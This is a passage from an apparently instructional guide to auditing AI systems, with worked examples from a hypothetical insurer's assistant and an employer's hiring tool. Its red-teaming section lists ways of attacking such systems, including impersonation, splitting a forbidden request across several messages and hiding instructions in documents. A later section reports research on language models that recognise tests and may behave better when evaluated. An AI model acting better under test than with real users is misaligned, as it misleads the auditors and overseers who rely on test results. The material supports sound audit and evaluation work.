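| Enterprise agency | Helps decide on COVID-19 support for businesses | Inadequate IT controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Helps award housing benefit | Inadequate IT controls |
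| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Inadequate IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The identity data office and the migration directorate had both outsourced their algorithms without agreeing on responsibilities. The digitisation minister promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings, but the auditors found the responses of the police and the migration service worrying.

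The Netherlands Court of Audit chose these nine algorithms through a risk analysis, so the proportion that failed is weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general. The passport case also shows a limit of process evidence. The auditors found that the identity data office could not tell whether its algorithm assessed photographs correctly, and warned that this could lead to discrimination. Testing whether it did would require running photographs of people with different skin tones through the algorithm and comparing the error rates.

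Withdrawing an algorithm can also bring risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

A broader investigation in October 2024 suggested that many agencies still lacked basic evidence. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems in current or past use. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) puts the number in regular use at 120. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms. The auditors also concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. An auditor should therefore redo a vendor's or manager's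 risk classification from the facts, especially when a low rating would mean less work for whoever assigned it.

### What a certificate covers

A vendor may send an auditor a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, instead of answering her questions. ISO describes the standard as requirements for setting up, running and improving an *AI management system*. Such a system is the set of policies, objectives and processes that an organisation uses to manage the AI it develops, provides or uses.

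A certificate therefore concerns the organisation. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* describes the cloud company's own certificate as independent confirmation that it is "taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities" in AI. The insurer's vendor may well be doing the same, and its assistant could still miss one complaint in five. The vendor might have set a target of catching 80% of complaints, which is too low for the insurer, and then managed it well by measuring the rate every month and reporting it to management.

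The quality of a certificate also depends on who issued it. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The new standard covers auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, audit length, surveillance and recertification (ISO/IEC, 2025). Authorities that accredit certifiers can use it as their criterion. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, from the British standards body BSI (2025), describes the certification of AI management systems as a new market that needs specific competence criteria.

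Product certification is a separate process under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. A product certifier may reuse documents from a management system certification to avoid testing the same thing twice, but a management system certificate doesn't replace a product certificate.

The insurer's auditor should check which organisation the certificate names, which of its activities are in scope and whether the certifier is accredited. The vendor's certificate may not cover the company that supplies the language model. If the certificate passes these checks, she can rely on it for some questions about how the vendor manages risk and use the time saved to test the assistant.

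### Does good process lead to good behaviour?

The case for relying on process evidence is that people choose a system's data, instructions and tests, and these choices affect what it does. Sound procedures make bad choices less likely and help people catch the ones they make. Organisations with sound procedures should therefore tend to have systems that behave better.

This is plausible, and Kim and colleagues say it is widely accepted that process shapes behaviour. But they say testing the idea would take long studies across several fields. Researchers would have to rate many organisations' processes, measure how often their systems failed over the following years, and see whether the ratings predicted the failures. They would also need to separate the effect of governance from that of engineering skill, because a company that can afford a governance team can probably afford better engineers.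 Organisations may also adopt procedures mainly for show, which would weaken any link between ratings and failures.

Without such studies, an auditor can't convert a maturity rating into an error rate. To check a criterion like the 95% handover rate, she still needs a sample of conversations.

Defenders of process evidence rightly reply that some failures are too rare to test for. If the assistant showed a customer someone else's medical documents once in every 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of catching it. The auditor can read the software that controls access to documents and check who may change it, whether a second engineer reviews each change, and whether the system sends an alert when a document reaches the wrong account.

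Process evidence may also stay valid for longer. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of a model, of the technical systems around it and of an organisation's governance. They consider model audits the most direct source of evidence about dangerous capabilities, but think this evidence goes out of date fastest because models and the methods for attacking them change quickly. They expect evidence about governance to last longer because governance changes slowly. These are judgements about companies that build the most advanced models, and the researchers did not measure how long each kind of evidence stays valid. Their reasoning also seems to apply to the insurer, whose vendor may update the model several times before the complaints procedure changes.

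Auditors need process evidence for rare failures, but that evidence may be inaccurate. A response plan can look excellent on paper and fail the first time someone needs it. Where possible, the auditor should therefore ask staff to carry out the control while she watches. If the insurer says it can withdraw the assistant within an hour, she can ask it to do so on a Sunday evening and time the whole process, including finding someone who has the password.

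## Designing tests of a system's outputs

The auditor can time how fast staff withdraw the assistant to learn how quickly the insurer could stop a fault. But to learn how often the assistant makes mistakes, she has to give it inputs and judge the outputs, and for many inputs nobody has written down the right answer.

A *test oracle* is the engineering term for whatever determines whether a test has passed. For a payment program, the oracle is the written rule about signatures. A customer's question such as "Why is my claim taking so long?" has many acceptable replies. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains why people can't simply label the right answers by hand. A language model's outputs are open-ended and vary at random, several responses to one input may be valid, and small changes in wording or context can alter the result. Human labellers may also disagree about what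 is correct. With the ranking tool, the employer finds out late or never whether a ranking was right, because it learns how well applicants do the job only by hiring them.

### Waiting for the outcome

When a system predicts an event, an auditor can compare its predictions with what happened. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had bought from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software. Every 15 minutes, the model scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it alerted staff when the score was high.

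*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covers 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC (here, the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without) was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the stays with alerts, about 12%, involved sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one with the condition.

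Epic's accuracy figure differed from the University of Michigan's because the two measured different things, not because Epic had miscalculated. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted, which are of little use to a doctor who has started treatment. Before comparing a vendor's accuracy with their own result, auditors should therefore ask how the vendor defined the outcome and when it made the prediction.

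Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, this time in line with Epic's figures, and it beat the old version in all four systems. But to catch 60% of cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. The share of correct alerts ranged from 13% to 26%. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts, so local testing matters even when the vendor's figures are sound.

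Many hospitals do some of this testing. In a national survey analysed by ONC, the US government's health IT office, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Only 71% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% a year earlier. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives lower figures for local evaluation, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. It also reports that hospitals serving the most vulnerable patients tested less. Hospitals reported on themselves in the ONC survey, and could have counted anything from a study like Michigan's to a brief look at a chart as an evaluation. Bought models are common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2025 used models from their records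 vendor and 68% used models from other companies.

Outcomes can mislead an auditor, for example when the system influences them. A sepsis alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, which researchers then count as signs of sepsis, so the model looks more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version's launch, which suggests the effect was small there.

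Outcomes can also be missing for the people who matter most to the test. The employer can compare scores with job performance only for applicants it hired. If the tool wrongly ranks good applicants at the bottom, the employer never sees them work. The employer could interview a small random sample of low-ranked applicants. This takes recruiters some time, but it is one of the few ways to find such mistakes.

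The recorded outcome may also be a poor measure of what people care about. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that used health care costs to decide which patients needed extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were significantly sicker than White patients. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs could have approved it. The employer's auditor should likewise find out whether a "successful" applicant in the training data was someone who did the job well or someone a recruiter liked.

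### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor who doesn't know the right answer may still know that two inputs should get the same one. *Metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, uses this idea. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the rule for a pair of inputs as:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

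Here f is the system, x₁ the original input and x₂ the altered one. If the inputs are related by Rᵢ (for example, one is a translation of the other), the outputs must be related by Rₒ (for example, they are equal). The auditor writes the rule once and can then apply it to thousands of inputs without labelling any.

Three pairs for the insurer and the employer could be:

| System | Original input | Altered input | Expected result |
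|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | "I have written three times now and I am still waiting." | The same message in Polish | It passes both to the complaints team |
| Ranking tool | An application from Anna Becker | The same application from Ayşe Yılmaz | Both get the same score |
| Ranking tool | "Captain of the chess club" | "Captain of the women's chess club" | Both get the same score |

An experimental Amazon model learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts, and the chess club pair would have caught this fault. Tests like the second pair, often called *counterfactual* tests, are older than AI hiring tools. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with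 African American names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the same design to language models that assess invented candidates for real job postings.

A test that uses first names to signal race and gender needs several names for each group, because any single name may also suggest an age or a social class. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and treats them as signals rather than facts about anyone's identity.

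Other pairs of inputs should produce different results. Adding a relevant qualification to an application should not lower its score, and an assistant should stop telling a customer to wait for payment once its input shows that the claim has been refused.

Random variation in the assistant's behavior complicates the comparison between English and Polish. Suppose it passes on each complaint with 95% probability in either language. Two independent attempts at the same complaint will then have different outcomes 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), so a 9.5% mismatch between the languages would not be evidence that language matters. The auditor should count the mismatches in each direction. If the assistant passes on 30 complaints only in English and four only in Polish, language probably matters.

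Cho and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on what these tests catch. They collected 191 rules from earlier papers, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and a smaller open model. The outputs broke the rules 18% of the time on average, and up to 80% for one rule. Newer models may well do better, but two other results probably matter more to an auditor.

One problem is false alarms. When the researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. Often the alteration had changed the meaning, as when a program meant to introduce a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases both answers were acceptable, but the comparison software treated them as different. Yes/no outputs, such as whether the assistant passed on a complaint, avoid this second problem.

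The other result concerns faults the tests miss. Cho and colleagues had the right answers for the original inputs, so they could compare the two kinds of test:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pair test passed | About 53% | About 27% |
| Pair test failed | About 11% | About 10% |

Most of the 11% were faults that checking the original answer alone would have missed. But when the original answer was wrong, the paired test still passed in 27 of 37 cases, because the model tended to make the same mistake twice. Paired tests check only consistency, so an assistant that ignores every complaint in every language would pass.

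A name swap can also miss discrimination that doesn't depend on names. Some products remove names before scoring, so the model receives two identical applications. The tool could still mark down applicants for career breaks, which may be more common among women. The auditor has to look at results for real applicants to find that.

### Comparing groups

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members that a system selects. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose 200 women and 250 men apply, and the employer shortlists the first 115 names on the tool's list, of whom 40 are women and 75 are men:

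- Women's selection rate: 40 / 200 = 20%
- Men's selection rate: 75 / 250 = 30%
- Impact ratio for women: 20% / 30% = 0.67

American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning threshold, under the *four-fifths rule*. To reach it here, the employer would have to shortlist 48 women without changing the number of men shortlisted.

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on this kind of ratio. The ratio is easy to calculate, even without knowing the right answers, but it omits a lot, including how many people were in each group. If the employer shortlists two of ten women and three of ten men, the ratio is also 0.67, but shortlisting one more woman would close the gap.

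The result also depends on where recruiters stop reading. If they read only the first 50 names, and eight of these are women, the selection rates are 4% for women and 16.8% for men, and the ratio falls to 0.24. The auditor should calculate the ratio at the point where recruiters stop, which she should have learned from the interviews.

A low ratio doesn't reveal the cause. Fewer of the women may have had a licence that the job requires, or the tool may have penalised career breaks. The auditor would need to compare applicants with similar qualifications, and then ask whether the job needs the qualifications that explain the gap.

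Even when the ratio of selection rates is 1, the tool may not work equally well for everyone. It could shortlist 30% of men and 30% of women, but choose the best men and pick the women at random. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a hospital triage system that was right for 78.5% of adults but only 67.1% of children, a gap that selection rates would not show. The ratio also excludes anyone who never applied, and the overall rate for women can hide a much lower rate for older women or women from an ethnic minority.

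### Trying to make the system fail

Some outputs are wrong whatever the question. For example, the assistant must never reveal another customer's medical documents. The auditor can recognise that failure without a reference answer, but she needs an input that causes it, and ordinary customers may not enter one for years.

In *adversarial testing*, or *red teaming*, testers look for inputs that make the system fail. They might pretend to be a relative or a member of staff, spread a forbidden request over several messages, or hide instructions in a document that the system will read. One success proves that a failure is possible, but a hundred unsuccessful attempts don't rule it out, since a more skilled tester might succeed.

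People often misread the success rate. Suppose 60 of the testers' 500 attempts succeed, or 12%. If one in 10,000 conversations contains a similar attempt, about 12 conversations per million will go wrong this way, not 120,000. But 12% understates the risk from a determined attacker. Someone who can try 20 times, with the same chance each time, has a 92% chance (1 − 0.88²⁰) of succeeding at least once. The auditor should report the rate together with how hard the testers tried and what they had access to.

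Difficult prompts can be a poor guide to whether a new model is better than the last. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. One used prompts that had made earlier models fail. The other took an ordinary sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply.

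For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, estimates based on the ordinary conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those based on the difficult prompts. But overall, the estimates from ordinary conversations were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, and the worst was 21 times too low. Like any random sample, the conversations will also probably miss very rare failures, so an auditor needs ordinary conversations to estimate how often failures happen and adversarial tests to look for the rare, serious ones.

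### Building the test set

A *test set* is a collection of test cases, each with an input and a rule for deciding whether the output is acceptable. The insurer's auditor can build hers from three sources:

| Source | Example | What a failure tells her |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | Randomly chosen conversations from the last quarter | How often customers meet this problem |
| Risk scenarios | A caller asks for her ex-husband's medical report | The assistant is vulnerable to a known danger |
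| Past incidents | A customer complains and immediately closes the window | An old fault has come back, or nobody fixed it |

To test the system on real traffic, she draws conversations at random from the full log, removes personal details and keeps the spelling mistakes. She replays each one up to a chosen customer message and checks the next reply, as Williams and colleagues did. The risk scenarios come from her criteria, from staff who know what goes wrong and from the harms in the insurer's risk assessment. The past incidents come from complaints, the regulator's letters and corrections staff made by hand. As with the criteria, she should set the rule for each case in advance, and she should withhold some cases from the vendor.

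The auditor should report the three results separately. If 15 of 300 ordinary conversations fail (5%) and 40 of 100 risk scenarios fail (40%), the combined rate of 13.75% is not the failure rate for either group.

Even when the auditor samples from real traffic, she may need to take extra cases from small groups and then weight the results by each group's share of that traffic. The assistant handed over 40% of Polish complaints and about 99% of the others. If half her test complaints are in Polish, the unweighted average is about 69%. But Polish complaints make up only 5% of real complaints, so the correct overall rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 99%, or about 96%.

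Replays are imperfect because a real customer would have reacted to the new reply, and the claim that was open in March may be closed by June. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one. In a separate experiment with coding agents, they had a language model imitate the agents' tools. Another model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, at first mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. The insurer can more simply save a copy of the claims database from the day of each conversation.

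Auditors without access to logs can use public conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat worked surprisingly well for a general chatbot, but it probably contains few insurance complaints. If the assistant is new, the insurer's old emails and call transcripts would be a better source.

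Public benchmarks are even less representative of how one company's customers use a system. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, about 39% relied at least partly on whatever data were easy to get, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. About half came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

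Benchmarks also usually test the model alone. Davis and colleagues cite a review in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. A high score may help the insurer decide which assistants to try, but it can't show that complaints reach the right mailbox.

### Asking what drove a score

*Feature attribution* methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The simplest method is to change one feature and measure how the score changes. If removing a two-year career break from an application raises the applicant's score from 62 to 71, the break's attribution is −9 points. More elaborate methods, such as those based on *Shapley values*, average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

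An auditor can use the results to decide what to investigate. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues give as one of the likely reasons for its poor performance. An auditor who saw antibiotics near the top of the list could have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or detecting that a doctor already suspected it. Similarly, a large negative contribution from the word "women's" would have led her to the chess club test.

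Feature attributions can mislead an auditor in at least three ways. Removing a two-year career break from an application without adding two years of experience creates an applicant who could not exist, and the tool's score for that applicant may be meaningless. When two features carry the same information, the method may split the contribution between them, so neither looks important. A list of attributions can also show no contribution from ethnicity but a large one from postcode, which often reveals ethnicity.

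An auditor is safest treating an attribution as a suspicion and testing it. If the method attributes low scores to career breaks, she can compare the scores of real applicants who have similar experience, some with breaks and some without. She should not clear the tool just because nothing on the method's list of features looks suspicious.

Casper and colleagues consider a language model's account of its own reasons unreliable. The account may also omit information present in the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines whether six open models distinguished test questions from ordinary conversation. The researchers could tell the two apart from every model's activations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions gave no sign that the model had noticed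 a test.

### When the system recognises a test

That finding raises a problem for every test of a system's outputs, because a system that recognises a test might behave better during it than it does with customers. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to do this, but a language model could learn to do it in training without anyone intending it.

Language models are good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use, and the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three large American developers did better than its predecessors, so today's models can probably do at least as well. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a similar task, it labelled at least 98.9% of standard tests as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style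 questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of the replayed conversations.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal signal for being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested, and another that found recognising a test and acting on it to be separate abilities.

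The results may differ because the studies used different models and measured different things. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether an advanced model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Li and colleagues treat the frequency of such remarks as a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, since it can do so without saying so.

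The insurer's auditor can use another paired test to check whether this affects her own results. She takes 200 real complaints and writes a tidy version of each, with perfect grammar, a policy number like 12345 and a customer called Test User. If the assistant passes on 198 of the tidy complaints and 182 of the originals, it does better on messages that look like tests. It might be recognizing them as tests, or tidy messages might be easier to understand. Either way, she should use the originals to estimate how the assistant treats customers, and send some of them unannounced through the live chat.

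## How many cases to test and how to grade them

Suppose the auditor replays 59 randomly chosen complaints and the assistant hands over all of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but an assistant that misses one complaint in 50 would produce the same result about 30% of the time. The auditor still needs to know how high the true failure rate could be.

### What a clean result proves

If the assistant misses a share p of all complaints, the probability that it hands over n independent ones without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The *upper confidence bound* is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. The auditor sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

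p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n, so statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Cases, all passed | Upper bound | A claim the insurer could then make |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | The assistant hands over at least 95% of complaints |
| 299 | 1% | It gives a wrong deadline in at most one conversation in 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | It shows customers other people's documents in at most one conversation in 1,000 |

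The last claim is weaker than it sounds. If the insurer has 200,000 conversations a year, a 0.1% rate would mean 200 customers seeing documents they shouldn't.

Kaur (2026) uses this arithmetic in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to defend safety tests against critics who consider them nearly worthless. A clean run of 520 cases, the size of one popular benchmark, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, which is useful for common failures. But if a system fails once in 10,000 cases, the same test would find no failures 95% of the time, and an auditor would need about 30,000 cases to reduce that chance to 5%. For failures rarer than about one in 70,000, Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean cases would be weak evidence of safety, and recommends other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

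### When the test finds failures

With k failures in n cases, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would happen only 5% of the time. This is the *Clopper–Pearson* bound, which most statistical software can calculate. Each failure raises the number of cases she needs. To show a failure rate of at most 5%, she needs:

| Failures found | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 90% confidence |
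|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45 |
| 1 | 93 | 77 |
| 2 | 124 | 105 |

The figures for 90% confidence are from *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the method to software trained to control simulated robots.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers find 400 complaints in a quarter. If the assistant missed 12 of them, the measured miss rate is 3% and the upper bound is 4.8%, so the assistant meets the criterion. With 13 misses, the upper bound is 5.1% and the assistant fails.

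A larger sample mostly helps a good assistant, so a vendor confident in its product should want one. An assistant that really hands over 98% of complaints has only a 30% chance of missing none in 59 cases, but a 94% chance of missing no more than 12 in 400.

Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes many more cases than setting a limit on the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that an auditor would need about 3,700 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had halved a 1% failure rate.

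When the whole population is small, she can check fewer cases. If customers sent only 100 complaints in Polish and she checks 45 at random without finding a miss, she can say with 95% confidence that the assistant missed fewer than five of the 100. This calculation uses the *hypergeometric* distribution, which accounts for the shrinking number of unchecked complaints as she works through the sample.

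### When the calculation fails

These bounds require a random sample from the right population. Suppose reviewers can't read all 20,000 conversations, so they search for words such as "complaint" and "unacceptable", read the 3,000 conversations returned and find 500 complaints. Any complaints worded differently are among the other 17,000. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that reading only the search results can't put an upper bound on how many relevant items the search missed. The auditor has to randomly sample the conversations the search left out. If she reads 299 of them and finds no complaints, there could still be about 170 among the 17,000, so the search may have found only three-quarters of all complaints. She also has to settle on the search terms before reading this sample. If she changes them because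 of what she finds there, she needs a new sample.

Cases that resemble each other contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose she writes 30 complaints and has a language model reword each one to make ten versions. The assistant will tend to pass or fail the versions of a complaint together. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of versions per complaint and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so her 300 cases give about as much information as 158 independent ones. If all versions of a complaint had the same result, the 300 cases would give only as much information as 30. Kaur warns against putting the reduced number into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which assumes independent cases, and recommends a model that includes the correlation, such as the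 beta-binomial. However, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that standard methods for grouped data understate uncertainty when there are few groups, and that language model tests often draw on only two to ten sources.

Running one prompt many times creates the same problem in a more extreme form. Repetition does help her learn how the assistant treats that prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran safety prompts 20 times each on a small Llama model and found that a single run disagreed with the majority result for about 7.5% of prompts. Three runs reduced this to 5%. But running 15 complaints 20 times each still tests only 15 complaints. To estimate how often customers meet a failure, new complaints are a better use of those 300 runs.

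Published results often leave the unit unclear. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model said that four of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The company had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total. Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the share of harmful responses from this, because the report counted prompts. An auditor who receives such a figure from a vendor should ask for the number of prompts, runs and failures in the same unit.

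A sample can also be large and independent but unlike what customers send. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts with about 9,000 ordinary chatbot queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur had no data to check this. An auditor who finds no failures in one population can't use that result to limit the estimated failure rate in another without some reason to think the two are alike.

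People also change their behaviour after the test. Customers may discover that the word "lawyer" gets them through to a person, and fraudsters may find a phrase that makes the system disclose information. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows that even a valid upper limit on the failure rate covers only the period of the assessment. The paper reports a limit of 16.8% after zero failures in 20 trials (13.9% by the one-sided formula above).

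### When each result decides the next case

Few auditors stick to a fixed list of cases when something interesting turns up. An auditor who sees the assistant miss a Polish complaint will want to try another Polish complaint. This is a good way to find faults, but it makes the ordinary formula invalid for two reasons.

One problem is that she no longer has a random sample. If she concentrates on Polish and the assistant misses ten of 30 complaints, the 33% rate depends on which cases she chose, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often the assistant misses complaints across all the insurer's customers.

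An auditor can also bias the result by extending the test until she likes the outcome. Suppose an assistant misses exactly 5% of complaints, and she plans to pass it if it misses none in 59 cases. If it misses one, she extends the test to 93 cases and passes it if there are no more misses. If it misses a second, she extends the test to 124 cases under the same rule. Each test is valid on its own, with about a 5% chance of passing this assistant, but the chance that it passes at least one of the three is about 9%. With unlimited extensions, it would eventually pass.

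Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a method that lets her choose cases freely and stop at any time. They define a *failure mode* as a group that makes up at least a set share of all cases, such as 5%, and on which the system performs below a set threshold. The method tests two opposed hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis:** the system has no failure mode. If the evidence rejects this, the system fails the audit.
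- **The auditor's hypothesis:** her way of choosing cases will lead her to a failure mode within a budget of m cases. If the evidence rejects this, the system passes this particular audit.

The evidence takes the form of a bet. She starts with a stake of 1 and, before each case, names the group she suspects and draws a case from it at random. For the insurer, the model's hypothesis is that the assistant hands over at least 95% of complaints in every group. She bets that the true rate in the group she has chosen is only 80%. Each result multiplies her stake by how likely it would be at 80% divided by how likely it would be at 95%:

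- Handed over: 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84
- Missed: 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

If the assistant hands over exactly 95%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 4 ≈ 1, so she can't expect to gain. If it hands over more, she can expect to lose. In either case, by *Ville's inequality*, her stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whichever groups she bets on and whenever she stops. To limit the chance of a false alarm to α, she waits until her stake reaches 1/α before raising one.

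Suppose she tries five English complaints and the assistant hands over all of them. Her stake falls to 0.42. She then switches to Polish, and the assistant misses two, hands over one and misses another. Her stake goes to 1.7, 6.8, 5.7 and then 22.8, so she can report a failure mode after nine cases.

To pass the assistant, she makes the opposite bet, for example that the rate is 99%, but she can start only at case m because until then she might still find the fault. Zhou and colleagues prove that a procedure that limits false passes to 5% can't pass a good system more than 5% of the time before case m. From then on, each handover multiplies the stake by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, so she needs 73 handovers in a row to reach 20. With a budget of 40 cases (m = 40), she can pass the assistant at case 112 at the earliest.

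Zhou and colleagues report conclusions "sometimes with as few as 20 observations", but an auditor who doesn't know where a system is weak may need more. Their main experiment simulated a system that answered science questions and was weak in chemistry. A test needed only 15 to 25 cases when the auditor already knew which group was failing. Their adaptive auditor, a program that used each result to choose where to look next, needed more. It still did much better than plans fixed in advance, which often missed the weakness, so the faulty system passed.

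They also audited software that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without seeing the category labels. Again, an auditor who knew where to look was fastest. A small test is therefore realistic if the insurer's staff already suspect a problem with Polish complaints and the problem is large. Someone starting without a suspicion should plan for many more cases, and a weak auditor will pass almost anything. The experiments also used automated auditors, so it isn't clear how well people would choose their bets.

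An expert attacker who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100, according to Kaur. The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on how often such attacks succeed against faulty systems and against acceptable ones. If they succeed 90% of the time against faulty systems and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, a failed attack is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with a faulty one (0.9 / 0.1). If the rates are 90% and 85%, it is only 1.5 times as likely (0.15 / 0.1). The auditor can estimate the rate for faulty systems by having her testers attack a copy of the assistant with a planted fault.

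### When people grade the outputs

These calculations assume that someone can tell a pass from a failure. The logs show whether the assistant handed over a conversation, but people have to decide whether the customer was complaining, and they won't always agree.

The share of cases on which two graders agree can be misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose two reviewers each label ten of 100 conversations as complaints, but only five are the same conversations. They agree on 90 of the 100. Two reviewers who labelled 10% of conversations at random would agree on 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

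κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), two people who rated the relevance of engineering documents agreed on 72.8% of them, but their kappa was only 0.36. Another pair agreed on 76.7% and had a kappa of 0.51. An auditor should report both percent agreement and kappa, and preferably the full table of each rater's answers.

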